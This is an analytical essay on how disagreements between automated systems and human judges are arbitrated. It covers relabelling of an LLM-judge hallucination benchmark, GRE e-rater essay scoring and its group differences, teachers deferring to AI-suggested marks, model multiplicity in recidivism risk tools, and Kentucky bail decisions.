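Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used open arbitration to recheck whether summaries of news articles contained hallucinations (claims the article did not support). The three verdicts on each summary came from GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human experts who labelled the dataset. Each model gave a written reason and quoted the first unsupported passage it found.

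When the original label and the two models did not all agree, two of the paper's authors arbitrated. Each first worked alone but could see the label and both models' reasons and quotations. They then discussed the cases on which they differed. If they still disagreed, the label, the two models and the two arbiters each counted as one vote, and the majority decided.

In such a vote, the two arbiters' votes cancel out. If the models agree with each other, they outvote the label, and if they disagree, the label decides the result. A label that both models reject therefore always loses, however good the arguments of the arbiter defending it. The paper does not report how many cases went to a vote, but the number must have been small, because the arbiters had independently agreed on 87.8% of the 41 disputes in the QAGS-C dataset and 83% of the 100 they reviewed in SummEval. But both had read the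 same reasons before answering, so a persuasive mistake could have led them to the same wrong label.

The arbiters overturned 22 of the 41 labels in QAGS-C and 78 of the 100 in SummEval. Measured against the new QAGS-C labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

Most of the overturned labels had marked a summary as free of faults, but a model had found one. The arbiters accepted 16 of 17 such findings in QAGS-C and 56 of 61 in SummEval. When one or both models cleared a summary that the label had marked as faulty, the arbiters sided with the models in only 6 of 24 cases in QAGS-C and 22 of 39 in SummEval. An arbiter can check a quoted passage more easily than an all-clear, which points to nothing specific. In the British screening study by Warren and colleagues, arbiters who saw the AI's boxes without reasons rejected about three quarters of its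 early warnings.

### How displayed reasons can inflate a score

Suppose a model grades 100 summaries and disagrees with the label on 20. The other 80 labels are correct, and nobody rechecks them. A blind arbiter decides 90% of the disputed cases correctly. An informed arbiter reads the model's reasons and accepts its answer in every case where the model is right and in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. The next table shows the accuracy a researcher would report for the model.

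| | True accuracy | With the original labels | After blind arbitration | After informed arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 disputed labels are right | 80% | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Ten of the 20 are wrong | 90% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

In the first row, the informed arbiter overturns eight good labels, which wrongly raises the model's score by eight points. In the second row, the reasons help the arbiter find all ten bad labels, one more than the blind arbiter finds, but also lead the arbiter to overturn four good labels instead of one.

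Some of the increase comes from rechecking only the disputes. With a single model, every case under review already counts as its mistake, so its score can only rise or stay the same. Deciding the 20 cases by coin toss would raise it to about 90%. With two models, one can lose points when the arbiters accept the other's reasons. GPT-5 Mini lost six cases in QAGS-C this way but gained 16.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes of quotations from community discussions. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model and adopted many of them. The models then scored significantly higher against these workers' labels than against those of unaided workers. The task often had several defensible answers, so the higher scores do not show which labels were better. The workers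 were also not arbitrating, because they labelled every quotation, not only disputed ones.

### The case for showing reasons

Atasoy and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a correction of faulty labels. The summarized articles averaged nearly 400 words. A reader can easily miss one unsupported detail in a summary of an article that long, but can confirm it quickly once someone points it out. In six QAGS-C cases, Gemini found a fault that both GPT-5 Mini and the original label had missed. The arbiters agreed with Gemini every time, so they were evidently not just following the majority.

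The blind study provides independent evidence that such errors are common. One of its benchmarks, HaluEval, tests whether short answers are faithful to a supplied text. GPT-6 and JEV both contradicted the label in 26 HaluEval cases, and the final decisions supported the judges in 24 of them. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's accuracy on the 240 answers from 86.7% to 98.3%. A large rise after arbitration therefore does not prove that displayed reasons misled anyone. Arbiters can also find many bad labels without seeing the models' reasons, at least when the answers are short.

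Neither study tried both procedures on the same disputes, so the size of any bias from reading the models' reasons is unknown. A better procedure might combine the two, with the arbiter recording a blind decision before reading the reasons. A persuasive mistake may still sway an arbiter who has already committed to an answer, so a second blind arbiter could check a sample of the revisions to see whether the reasons had improved the labels or only brought them closer to the models' answers.

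### What a sound procedure would record

Researchers should randomise the order in which the arbiter sees the responses or reasons, as Li and colleagues did, and record that order. They should record whether the arbiter could see the original label or the judges' verdicts, reasons or names. They should also describe any part a language model plays in the process, even if it only chooses cases for review. Arbiters need a way to leave a case undecided, as happened with 36 of Li and colleagues' 183 cases, because forcing a choice between two equally good responses would favour one judge without grounds.

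The same arbiter should decide some cases twice, with an interval in between. Neither study reports doing this, so nobody knows how often their arbiters would have made the same decision again.

Finally, arbiters should recheck a random sample of the cases on which the judges and the label agree. Medical statisticians have long known about the problem of leaving such cases unchecked from "discrepant resolution", in which a third test settles only the cases on which two others disagree. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended testing at least some of the agreed cases as well. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also covers discrepant resolution and its problems.

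Atasoy and colleagues assumed that a label was correct whenever all three sources agreed on it. Li and colleagues rechecked 20 of the 827 cases in their study where this happened. The final decision matched the label in 18 and was undecided in two. That is reassuring, but with so few cases checked, the error rate among the 827 could still be as high as about 15%, or more than 100 wrong labels. If a random sample of 300 cases contained no errors, that upper limit would fall to about 1%.

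## Essay marking by a person and a machine

The researchers who adjudicated between AI judges could leave a case undecided, but an examination board has to give every candidate a score. ETS, the American non-profit organisation that runs the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, scored the writing of about 786,000 people between July 2022 and June 2025, according to its *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2026). A trained person and ETS's scoring software, e-rater, each score every essay. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, another person reads the essay.

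Human readers judge the overall quality of an essay on a six-point scale. ETS trains its e-rater software on thousands of essays that people have scored. The software then measures features of each new essay, such as its grammatical errors, its vocabulary, and the number and length of its sections, and combines them using fixed weights into a score that can include fractions.

### A machine score as a check

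ETS at first used the e-rater score only to check the human reader's score, and never averaged it into the result. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) explain the rule in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*. If the two scores differ by half a point or less, the human score stands. If they differ by more, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. A third person reads the essay if the first two differ by more than a point.

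Suppose a reader gives a 4 to two nearly equal essays. Essay A falls just inside the threshold and essay B just outside it, so B's final score depends on the second reader:

| Essay | First reader | e-rater | Difference | Second reader | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | None | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 |

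A second reader might also have given essay A a 3 or a 5, but nobody requested a second reading. A half-point difference is weak evidence that one person writes better than another. ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error* (2026) reports a standard error of 0.57 for the difference between two people's writing scores. But the standard deviation of all scores is only 0.85, so half a point can still move an applicant past many others.

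The rule favours people over software. Only human scores count, and ETS tolerated a full point of difference between two people but only half a point between a person and e-rater. The rule also protects the first reader's score, because the second reader's score is averaged with it instead of replacing it. The second reader is therefore not quite an arbiter. If the first reader gives a 4, e-rater gives 3.0 and the second reader gives a 3, the final score is 3.5.

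Ramineni and colleagues expected a half-point threshold to send 41% of essays on one GRE task and 47% on the other to a second reader, so the software would save only a little more than half of the second readings.

Checking a single reader's score with e-rater preserved most of the benefit of using a second reader. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes a test on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The test scored one sitting in several ways and compared each result with the full human score from the other sitting. With one reader per essay, the two scores were within half a point for 72.9% of people. Adding the e-rater check raised this to 75.5%, and using two readers for every essay raised it to 76.6%. The best result, 77.7%, came from combining one reader's score with e-rater's.

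### Averaging the two scores

That result supports letting the machine score count. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of computing the score and argued for replacing the check with a combined human and machine score.

ETS's current guides do not give the full rule. In its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), ETS states that the evaluation includes a score from e-rater, but gives no threshold. According to two test-preparation companies, Inspira Advantage (2026) and PrepScholar (*How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*), ETS averages the human and machine scores if they "closely agree". Otherwise, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores.

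Neither company defines "closely" with a number, though the threshold determines how much the machine can affect a score. If ETS kept the half-point threshold, averaging would change almost nothing. A machine score within half a point of a human 4 gives an average between 3.75 and 4.25, which ETS would round to the nearest half point, nearly always 4.0. The threshold would have to be wider for e-rater to have a real influence on a single essay's score.

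A one-point threshold can produce results that look perverse. Suppose the human reader again gives two essays a 4. If e-rater gives the first essay 3.1, the average is 3.55 and the reported score is 3.5. If e-rater gives the second essay 2.9, a second person reads it. If that person also gives a 4, the final score is 4.0. The second essay gets the higher score because e-rater rated it lower. Under this rule, e-rater's score counts as much as the reader's unless the two clearly disagree, in which case it doesn't count at all.

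The 77.7% figure is also weaker support for averaging than it seems. It shows that the combined score is consistent from one sitting to the next, but software that gives longer essays higher scores will consistently raise the score of a person who always writes at length, and whether that is fair depends on who tends to benefit.

### Groups that e-rater scores differently

ETS researchers have looked for differences between human and machine scores across groups of test takers for many years. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) found that average human and e-rater scores were close for most groups. The main exception was test takers from mainland China, whose essays on a general issue averaged 3.29 from human readers and 3.74 from e-rater. On the other task, criticising an argument, African American test takers averaged about 3.3 from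 human readers and 3.1 from e-rater.

Ramineni, Williamson and Weng found a similar pattern in GRE essays from 2009 and 2010, which they reported in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans* (2011). These are some of their averages for the issue task:

| Group | Essays | Human reader | e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
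| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 |

The Chinese language probably does not explain the gap for mainland China, because there was almost no gap for Taiwan. Bridgeman and his co-authors suspected that coaching schools on the mainland encouraged students to memorise long passages of general, grammatical text. Human readers mark such text down when it is off topic, but e-rater could not recognise it.

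Ramineni, Williamson and Weng looked for other causes by having five expert readers rescore 403 essays on which the human and machine scores were furthest apart. The reviews suggested that e-rater penalized language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content. The Chinese issue essays were longer than average and had more language errors, so the first two faults would have raised their machine scores.

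Good overall agreement can hide differences like these, as it did with e-rater, which on average met all of ETS's standards for agreement with human readers. Researchers therefore also check newer systems group by group. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a language model to score school essays and compared its scores by gender, ethnicity and whether students were still learning English. The e-rater figures cannot show how a language model would treat the same groups, since it may respond to quite different features of an essay.

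AI-written essays are a more recent problem. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) compared the scores that human readers and e-rater gave to GRE essays written by nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. ETS reports that e-rater scored these essays higher than the human readers did. The essays had excellent language even when the arguments were thin, and e-rater was trained on human writing, in which good language and good arguments usually go together.

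### Why some groups go to arbitration more often

If e-rater scores a group higher or lower on average than human readers do, more of that group's essays go to a second reader. Suppose the difference between the machine and human scores is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.61. The two scores would then differ by more than half a point, the threshold for a second reading, on about 41% of essays, which matches ETS's estimate for the issue task. If e-rater scores one group 0.45 points higher on average, as it did for mainland China, about 53% of that group's essays would go to a second reader. E-rater would have given the higher score in nearly nine tenths of those cases.

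Bridgeman and his co-authors pointed out that ETS used only human judgments in the final score, which greatly reduced the effect of e-rater's differences between groups. A second human reading also makes a score more reliable. But e-rater still determined which human scores got a second reading, so some of its bias can still affect the final scores.

A candidate might deserve a 3 but get 3.6 from e-rater because they belong to a group it scores too high. If the first reader gives a generous 4, the scores differ by only 0.4 and the mistake stands. If the first reader gives a harsh 2, the scores differ by 1.6 and a second person reads the essay. For this group, the rule catches harsh mistakes but misses generous ones. The opposite happens for a group that e-rater scores too low. If a candidate who deserves a 3 gets 2.4 from the software, a reader's mistaken 2 stands, but a mistaken 4 goes to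 a second reader.

With the half-point threshold, this effect appears to have been small. Ramineni and colleagues found no group differences of concern in the final scores. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately introduced a bias to imitate a version of e-rater trained on weaker candidates. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before, probably because more essays got a second human reading. Averaging offers less protection, because a machine score within the threshold is included in the final score.

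### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

These scoring rules assume that the second reader judges the essay independently. In a classroom, a teacher is more likely to see a suggested mark and decide whether to change it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how teachers make this decision when the suggested mark is wrong. The conflict was between a single suggested mark and the evidence the teacher could see.

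The experiment included 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged about 50 years of age and 20 years of experience. Each saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with one right answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. A computer also randomly assigned whether the mark appeared to come from a colleague or an automated grading system.

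The teachers then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the correct one. Despite its name, it does not compare groups of students. The gap would be 3 if a teacher left the 5 unchanged and 0 if the teacher corrected it fully.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
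|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (correct mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (correct mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an AI. The study's headline result is an adjusted difference of 0.30 points, which is 22% of the 1.38-point gap under the "colleague" label. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The rest comes from adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and personal characteristics. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which is fairly certain.

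The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect in either direction as large as the one for harsh marks.

The label mattered much less than the suggested mark. When the harsh 5 was labelled as a colleague's, teachers corrected only a little over half of the three-point error, although the list in front of them showed four right answers out of five. With the AI label, they corrected a little under half. They were even less willing to lower a generous mark, correcting only about 36% of the error when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. Some teachers may have disagreed that each answer was worth exactly two points, but the label effect remained when Goulas and colleagues moved the correct mark by a point.

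It is uncertain why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes a grader seem competent. The teachers rated the source of the mark after marking, and its perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label effect. But people who have just left a low mark in place may rate its source more highly to justify their decision. The competence explanation also does not fit well with another result, that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh.

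The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain, so the results don't show that a school's older staff would make better checkers, but they do give reason to doubt that confidence with technology is enough to make someone a good checker.

The experiment was also a short online survey that didn't affect any real student's grade. Ordinary marking is harder because teachers aren't given a list of which answers are right. Teachers might rely on the AI more when they are unsure or tired, or trust their own judgment more when a student's grade depends on it.

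### Would hiding the source help?

Hiding the label would stop teachers from treating an AI's mark differently from a colleague's. But it would probably do little about the larger problem, which is that teachers are reluctant to move far from a mark they have already seen. No group in the experiment saw an unlabelled mark, so it is also unclear whether teachers would treat one like a colleague's, like an AI's, or as something in between.

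Hiding the mark as well as its source should help more than hiding only the source, because a teacher cannot stay close to a number they have never seen. It would also be simpler for GRE essays, because a reader who saw a 4 and a 3.4 could easily guess which one came from the software.

A blind marker loses useful information, because e-rater and human readers make different mistakes. If a marker knows that e-rater gave an essay a 5 and a person gave it a 3, the obvious things to check are memorised passages, AI-written text and length without much content. If the marker knows only that the scores were 5 and 3, the lower score may simply have come from a harsh human reader. This is one reason disclosing the source can improve corrections, as it did among the radiologists in Strasbourg.

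In a classroom, the source of a mark can also indicate what the first marker knew about the student. Several of the Greek teachers commented that an AI would not know about a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. A colleague's surprising mark might reflect such knowledge, so a teacher could have good reason to give it more weight. In the experiment, though, the colleague's mark was wrong, and no private knowledge could justify it.

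An examination board can use the information without giving it to the marker. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that trained analysts already examine all GRE essays with software that detects similar text. ETS could have the second reader score a disputed essay blind, and separately send essays with unusually high machine scores to specialists who know e-rater's weaknesses.

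## How similar cases come to be treated differently

Courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The scores influence decisions about bail, parole and prison conditions, so two people with the same record can face very different outcomes if their scores differ. Part of the difference can come from the models, because equally accurate models may give the same person different scores. It can also come from the people who resolve those conflicts, if they decide identical cases differently.

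### Why equally accurate models disagree

Anyone who builds a risk model makes choices that have no single right answer, such as which past cases to train it on. Different choices produce models that disagree with each other, which is known as predictive multiplicity. This disagreement is hard to avoid when the outcome is hard to predict.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models, each on a different random sample of the same data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but only about half predicted that another would.

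Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If *B* models make predictions, *B*₀ of them "no" and *B*₁ of them "yes", then

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

When 100 models split 90 to 10, self-consistency is 1 − 1,800/9,900, or about 82%. When they split evenly, it is just under 50%, the lowest possible value. With random forests, a more flexible type of model, self-consistency was below 70% for about half the people in the COMPAS data. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 50%, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which model was used.

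*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026) found much less disagreement. The study examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The tool combines 43 facts about a prisoner, such as education, drug use and age at first offence. Singh and Castillo used the records of about 17,500 releases to build and test new scoring models. They ended up with 78 that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They then had the models predict which of 1,881 people released in 2019 would return to prison for a new crime within five years.

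Two models chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of these people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of them, and most of the rest had scores close to the cut-off. The models agreed this often even though they weighted the same facts quite differently. Under Singh and Castillo's worst-case formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time could agree about as few as 54% of people. The real models agreed far more often because they mostly made the same mistakes.

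Although pairs of models agreed 91% of the time on average, they disagreed more often about a minority of people. If all the disagreement concerns about 30% of people, two models disagree about a typical member of that group roughly 30% of the time (0.09/0.30). Nobody arbitrated these conflicts between models.

The COMPAS and Catalan results may differ for several reasons. Random forests can fit more complicated patterns than RisCanvi-style scoring models, and Cooper and colleagues varied the training data while Singh and Castillo did not. Singh and Castillo also kept only models that had small gaps between groups and in which a worse answer to any question could never lower the risk score. They suggest these restrictions may have made the predictions more similar.

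Fairness restrictions can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained models that differed only in a random starting number, then applied standard corrections to even out error rates between groups. In one test, which predicted students' performance, the corrected models agreed with each other on about half the students, but for 20% the prediction varied between models almost like a coin toss.

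Long and colleagues explain how this can happen with a model that consists of a single cut-off on one measurement. Without a fairness rule, one cut-off is the most accurate. If a fairness rule forbids that cut-off, the best permitted ones may lie on either side of it and be equally good. Anyone whose measurement falls between them gets a different prediction depending on which one the developer picks.

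Fairness corrections can increase disagreement between models, and a developer who checks only accuracy and the gap between groups could easily miss this. On Brazilian examination data, the corrections cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.04 and reduced accuracy only from 67% to 66%, but they also made the models disagree more. Averaging the scores of 30 models brought disagreement back to its original level. These figures come from education and may not apply to criminal risk, but they are a good reason to measure disagreement again after any fairness correction.

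### The arithmetic of identical cases

Suppose two models disagree about two defendants whose files are identical, and an arbiter decides each case separately, siding with model A with probability *p*. The cases end differently if the arbiter sides with A and then B, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or with B and then A, which has the same probability. The total is

2*p*(1 − *p*).

If an arbiter sides with A with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance of deciding two identical cases differently is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% at *p* = 0.5 and still 18% at *p* = 0.9, when the arbiter sides with A nine times in ten. The formula for self-consistency contains the same calculation, with models in place of the arbiter's repeated decisions.

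Arbiters also differ from one another. Let *p* vary between arbiters with mean *m* and variance *v*, and suppose that cases go to arbiters at random. If two different arbiters decide the two cases, their values of *p* are independent, and the average chance of different outcomes is

2*m*(1 − *m*).

If one arbiter decides both cases, the chance is the average of 2*p* − 2*p*². The average of *p*² is *m*² + *v*, so the result is

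2(*m*(1 − *m*) − *v*).

The two results differ by 2*v*, the part due to who gets the case. The next table applies the formulas to four imaginary offices.

| How often arbiters side with A | *m* | *v* | Two arbiters decide differently | One arbiter decides differently | Due to who gets the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Half of them 90%, half 50% | 0.7 | 0.04 | 42% | 34% | 8 points |
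| Half of them 90%, half 10% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 50% | 18% | 32 points |
| Half of them always, half never | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

In three of the offices, identical cases decided by different arbiters get different outcomes half the time, but the offices need different remedies. Where every arbiter sides with A 50% of the time, sending all the cases to one person would not change that rate, and the arbiters need better evidence. Where half the arbiters always side with A and half never do, each arbiter is consistent, and the office needs to agree on a standard. Similarly, much in the DNA cases depended on which laboratory or program happened to receive a defendant's sample.

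A panel can make decisions more consistent, but only if its members tend to favor the same side. If three arbiters vote independently and each sides with A 90% of the time, the majority sides with A 97% of the time, and the chance of deciding two identical cases differently falls from 18% with a single arbiter to about 5%. If each sides with A half the time, so does the majority, and the chance stays at 50%.

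The formula is easy to misuse because *p* refers to repeated decisions on the same file. An arbiter who sides with A in half of all disputes may be choosing A whenever the evidence supports it, and would decide each file the same way every time. An office therefore cannot calculate its inconsistency from how often it sides with A overall.

The overall effect also depends on how many cases are in dispute. Two randomly chosen Catalan models would disagree on 9% of people. Even if an arbiter settled every dispute by tossing a coin, only about 4.5% of all pairs of identical cases would get different outcomes. The figure would be considerably higher under a system with as much disagreement as the COMPAS random forests.

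### When one group has more disputed cases

Suppose the models disagree about 10% of the people in one group and 20% of those in another, and the arbiter decides half of each group's disputes against the person. Arbitration then goes against 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, although the arbiter treats both groups alike. An auditor who checked only the arbiter's decisions would find the same 50% rate in both groups and miss the disparity.

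To bring the second group's figure down to 5%, the arbiter would have to decide only a quarter of that group's disputes against the person, which would mean applying a different standard to each group. Reducing the number of disputes is a better remedy. A similar concern arose with the essay-marking software e-rater, about which groups' essays went to a second reader.

Models do not always disagree more about disadvantaged groups. Cooper and colleagues found practically no difference in self-consistency by race in the COMPAS data. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the models were less consistent about men than about women, but much of that gap disappeared when the researchers averaged groups of models before measuring how often the averaged models disagreed.

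In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) argue that a hiring model whose predictions are more arbitrary for a protected group could amount to discrimination under Canadian law, even if it does not reject more people from that group. Unstable predictions alone could put the group's members at a disadvantage, because they cannot tell which applications are worth their effort.

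### Consistent and still unjust

An arbiter who always sides with system A has *p* = 1 and never separates an identical pair, but can still treat many people unjustly. Suppose A rates 100 defendants as high risk, B rates them all as low risk, and 70 of them would not reoffend. Always following A wrongly labels those 70 as high risk. An arbiter who sided with B at random 70% of the time would separate 42% of identical pairs, but would make 42 mistakes on average, with 21 people wrongly labelled high risk and 21 wrongly labelled low risk. Always following B would be as consistent as always following A and would make 30 mistakes.

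RisCanvi shows that a consistent tool can be badly wrong. The version now in use missed 84% of the people in the 2019 group who reoffended. An external audit that Singh and Castillo cite found that its false alarm rate differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Staff who always deferred to it would repeat both faults in their own decisions.

Singh and Castillo propose a different fixed rule, which gives each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models. They rely on the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. They also argue that prisoners rarely have the information to show that an equally good model would have rated them lower, so the rule acts as an automatic appeal. The next table gives their results for the 2019 releases.

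| | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders rated high risk | Reoffenders rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| New scoring models, before the fairness search (average) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with the average new scoring model, the lowest-score rule would have spared about 200 of the 1,881 people a wrong high-risk label, but it would have missed about 77 more reoffenders. Whether that is better depends on how bad each mistake is, which accuracy does not measure.

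The improvement in accuracy may not carry over to other settings. The new scoring models wrongly rated 43% of non-reoffenders as high risk in 2019, compared with 26% in the data used to train them, so the lowest-score rule, which lowered everyone's score, had a large error to correct. On the training data, the rule was slightly worse than an ordinary scoring model at telling reoffenders from non-reoffenders when both groups had equal weight.

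*Cross-model Fairness* (Sokol, Kull and colleagues, 2022) reports that giving each person the most favourable prediction among several models reduced overall performance on credit and income data, especially with flexible models. The rule also becomes more lenient as the number of models grows. If each model independently had a 10% chance of clearing a person, at least one of ten would do so about 65% of the time. Somebody must therefore decide in advance how many models to consult and which ones qualify.

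### Kentucky judges and bail

Kentucky's bail system shows how judges overrule a risk score in real cases. The conflict there is between one automated system and one judge. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the state has formally scored defendants before trial since 1976. A points system rates their risk of being rearrested or missing a court date as low, moderate or high. The Intercept (2020) reported that in 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to consider such a score. From June 2011, the state also recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

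According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), following the recommendation in every case would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, and some judges did so far more often than others. A defendant's chance of avoiding money bail seems to have depended a good deal on the judge, although differences between judges' cases may explain part of the variation.

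*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail decisions before and after June 2011, when judges who already had access to defendants' risk levels began receiving advice based on them. Decisions not to demand money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Some of the increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the advice alone raised decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

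Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release let judges share the blame if the person then committed a crime. Releasing such a person is a visible mistake, whereas a judge who detains someone who would have behaved well is unlikely ever to find out. This would make judges quicker to overrule lenient advice than strict advice, even if the two were equally reliable.

Judges treated Black and white defendants differently even when the recommendation was the same. The Intercept reported a 2019 finding that judges were more likely to overrule a moderate score and demand cash bail if the defendant was Black. In later slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

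Defendants with the same score could still have different cases, because judges also had information about the alleged incident that the score did not fully capture. Black and white defendants may also have tended to appear before different judges. If the stricter judges heard more cases with Black defendants, the gap could exist even if each judge treated both groups alike. The gap would still be unfair to the defendants, but training individual judges to avoid racial bias would not remove it.

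An arbiter's *p* can also vary with the date of the decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election in competitive partisan contests were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Two similar defendants could therefore get different decisions from the same judge a few weeks apart.

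None of this proves that judges should always follow an algorithm's advice. The economist Doleac and a colleague simulated sentencing in which judges did so fully. Racial disparities might have increased slightly, and the largest change would have been more imprisonment of people under 23 relative to older defendants. In that setting, judges appear to have protected young people by overruling the algorithm, even though this made decisions less consistent.

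### Reviewers with unequal ability

Arbiters can also differ in skill, which is easier to measure for recognising faces than for predicting crime. Police and companies that use face-recognition software often have a person check each proposed match. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test. They also compared people's judgments of how alike faces were with those of six commercial and open-source systems.

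People varied widely in ability, and the systems' judgments were closest to those of the highest scorers. Agreement between people and systems sometimes differed for Black and white faces, but the pattern varied by system. Dobolyi concluded that an average person may be no better than a particular model, and that organisations should measure their reviewers' ability as they would a system's.

The study did not measure how often reviewers overrule a false match, but differences in their ability to do so could have serious effects. Suppose one reviewer rejects 90% of false matches and another rejects 60%. An innocent person whom the software has wrongly matched would have either a 10% or a 40% chance of being mistakenly confirmed as a match, depending on which reviewer is working that day.

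Choosing only the highest-scoring reviewers would probably reduce this problem. But if they see faces in much the same way as the software, they may share some of its mistakes, which would make their agreement a weaker check. Before relying on reviewers, an organisation should test them on some of the system's own false matches.

### Whether people should decide disputed cases

A common proposal is to let models decide the cases on which they agree and send the rest to people. Cooper and colleagues built a version in which a group of models gives no prediction when its self-consistency is too low. This keeps a person's outcome from depending on which model was chosen, but it may only move the arbitrariness from the model to the reviewer.

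A human arbiter could make the treatment of identical cases less consistent. A prison service that uses one model for everyone gives identical files identical scores, even though the choice of model may be arbitrary. If the Catalan service picked a model at random for each prisoner, identical pairs in the contested group would get different predictions about 30% of the time. An arbiter who chose one answer 70% of the time would give different decisions to 42% of those pairs. To be more consistent than the random choice of model, the arbiter would have to choose the same answer at least 82% of the time.

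Repeating the same arbitrary choice for everyone also has a drawback. Ganesh and colleagues warn that if many employers use one hiring system, it may shut the same people out of every job. Suppose five employers each leave a borderline applicant to a different arbiter, who has an even chance of rejecting the person. The chance that all five reject the applicant is only about 3%, but if the employers share a model that rejects the applicant, all five will. Inconsistency has this advantage only where people get several independent chances, and a defendant usually gets one bail hearing at a time.

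Supporters of human review reply that people may know relevant facts that were not given to the model. Two defendants can have the same score even though one has just found a job and the other has just lost a home. Deciding their cases differently may be correct, because they are alike only in the information the model received. Singh and Castillo cite research finding that assessments of reoffending are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method but can overrule the model. They recommend using such tools only to support professionals' decisions.

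That is a good argument for review by someone who has extra information, but a much weaker one for having a person review the same file. The cases that models disagree on tend to be hard. In Cooper and colleagues' income data, predictions were wrong about 40% of the time in the cases their method set aside, compared with 8% in the cases it kept. There is little reason to expect a reviewer who reads only the facts the models used to do much better. An interview, or a phone call to check an address, would give the reviewer information the models didn't have.

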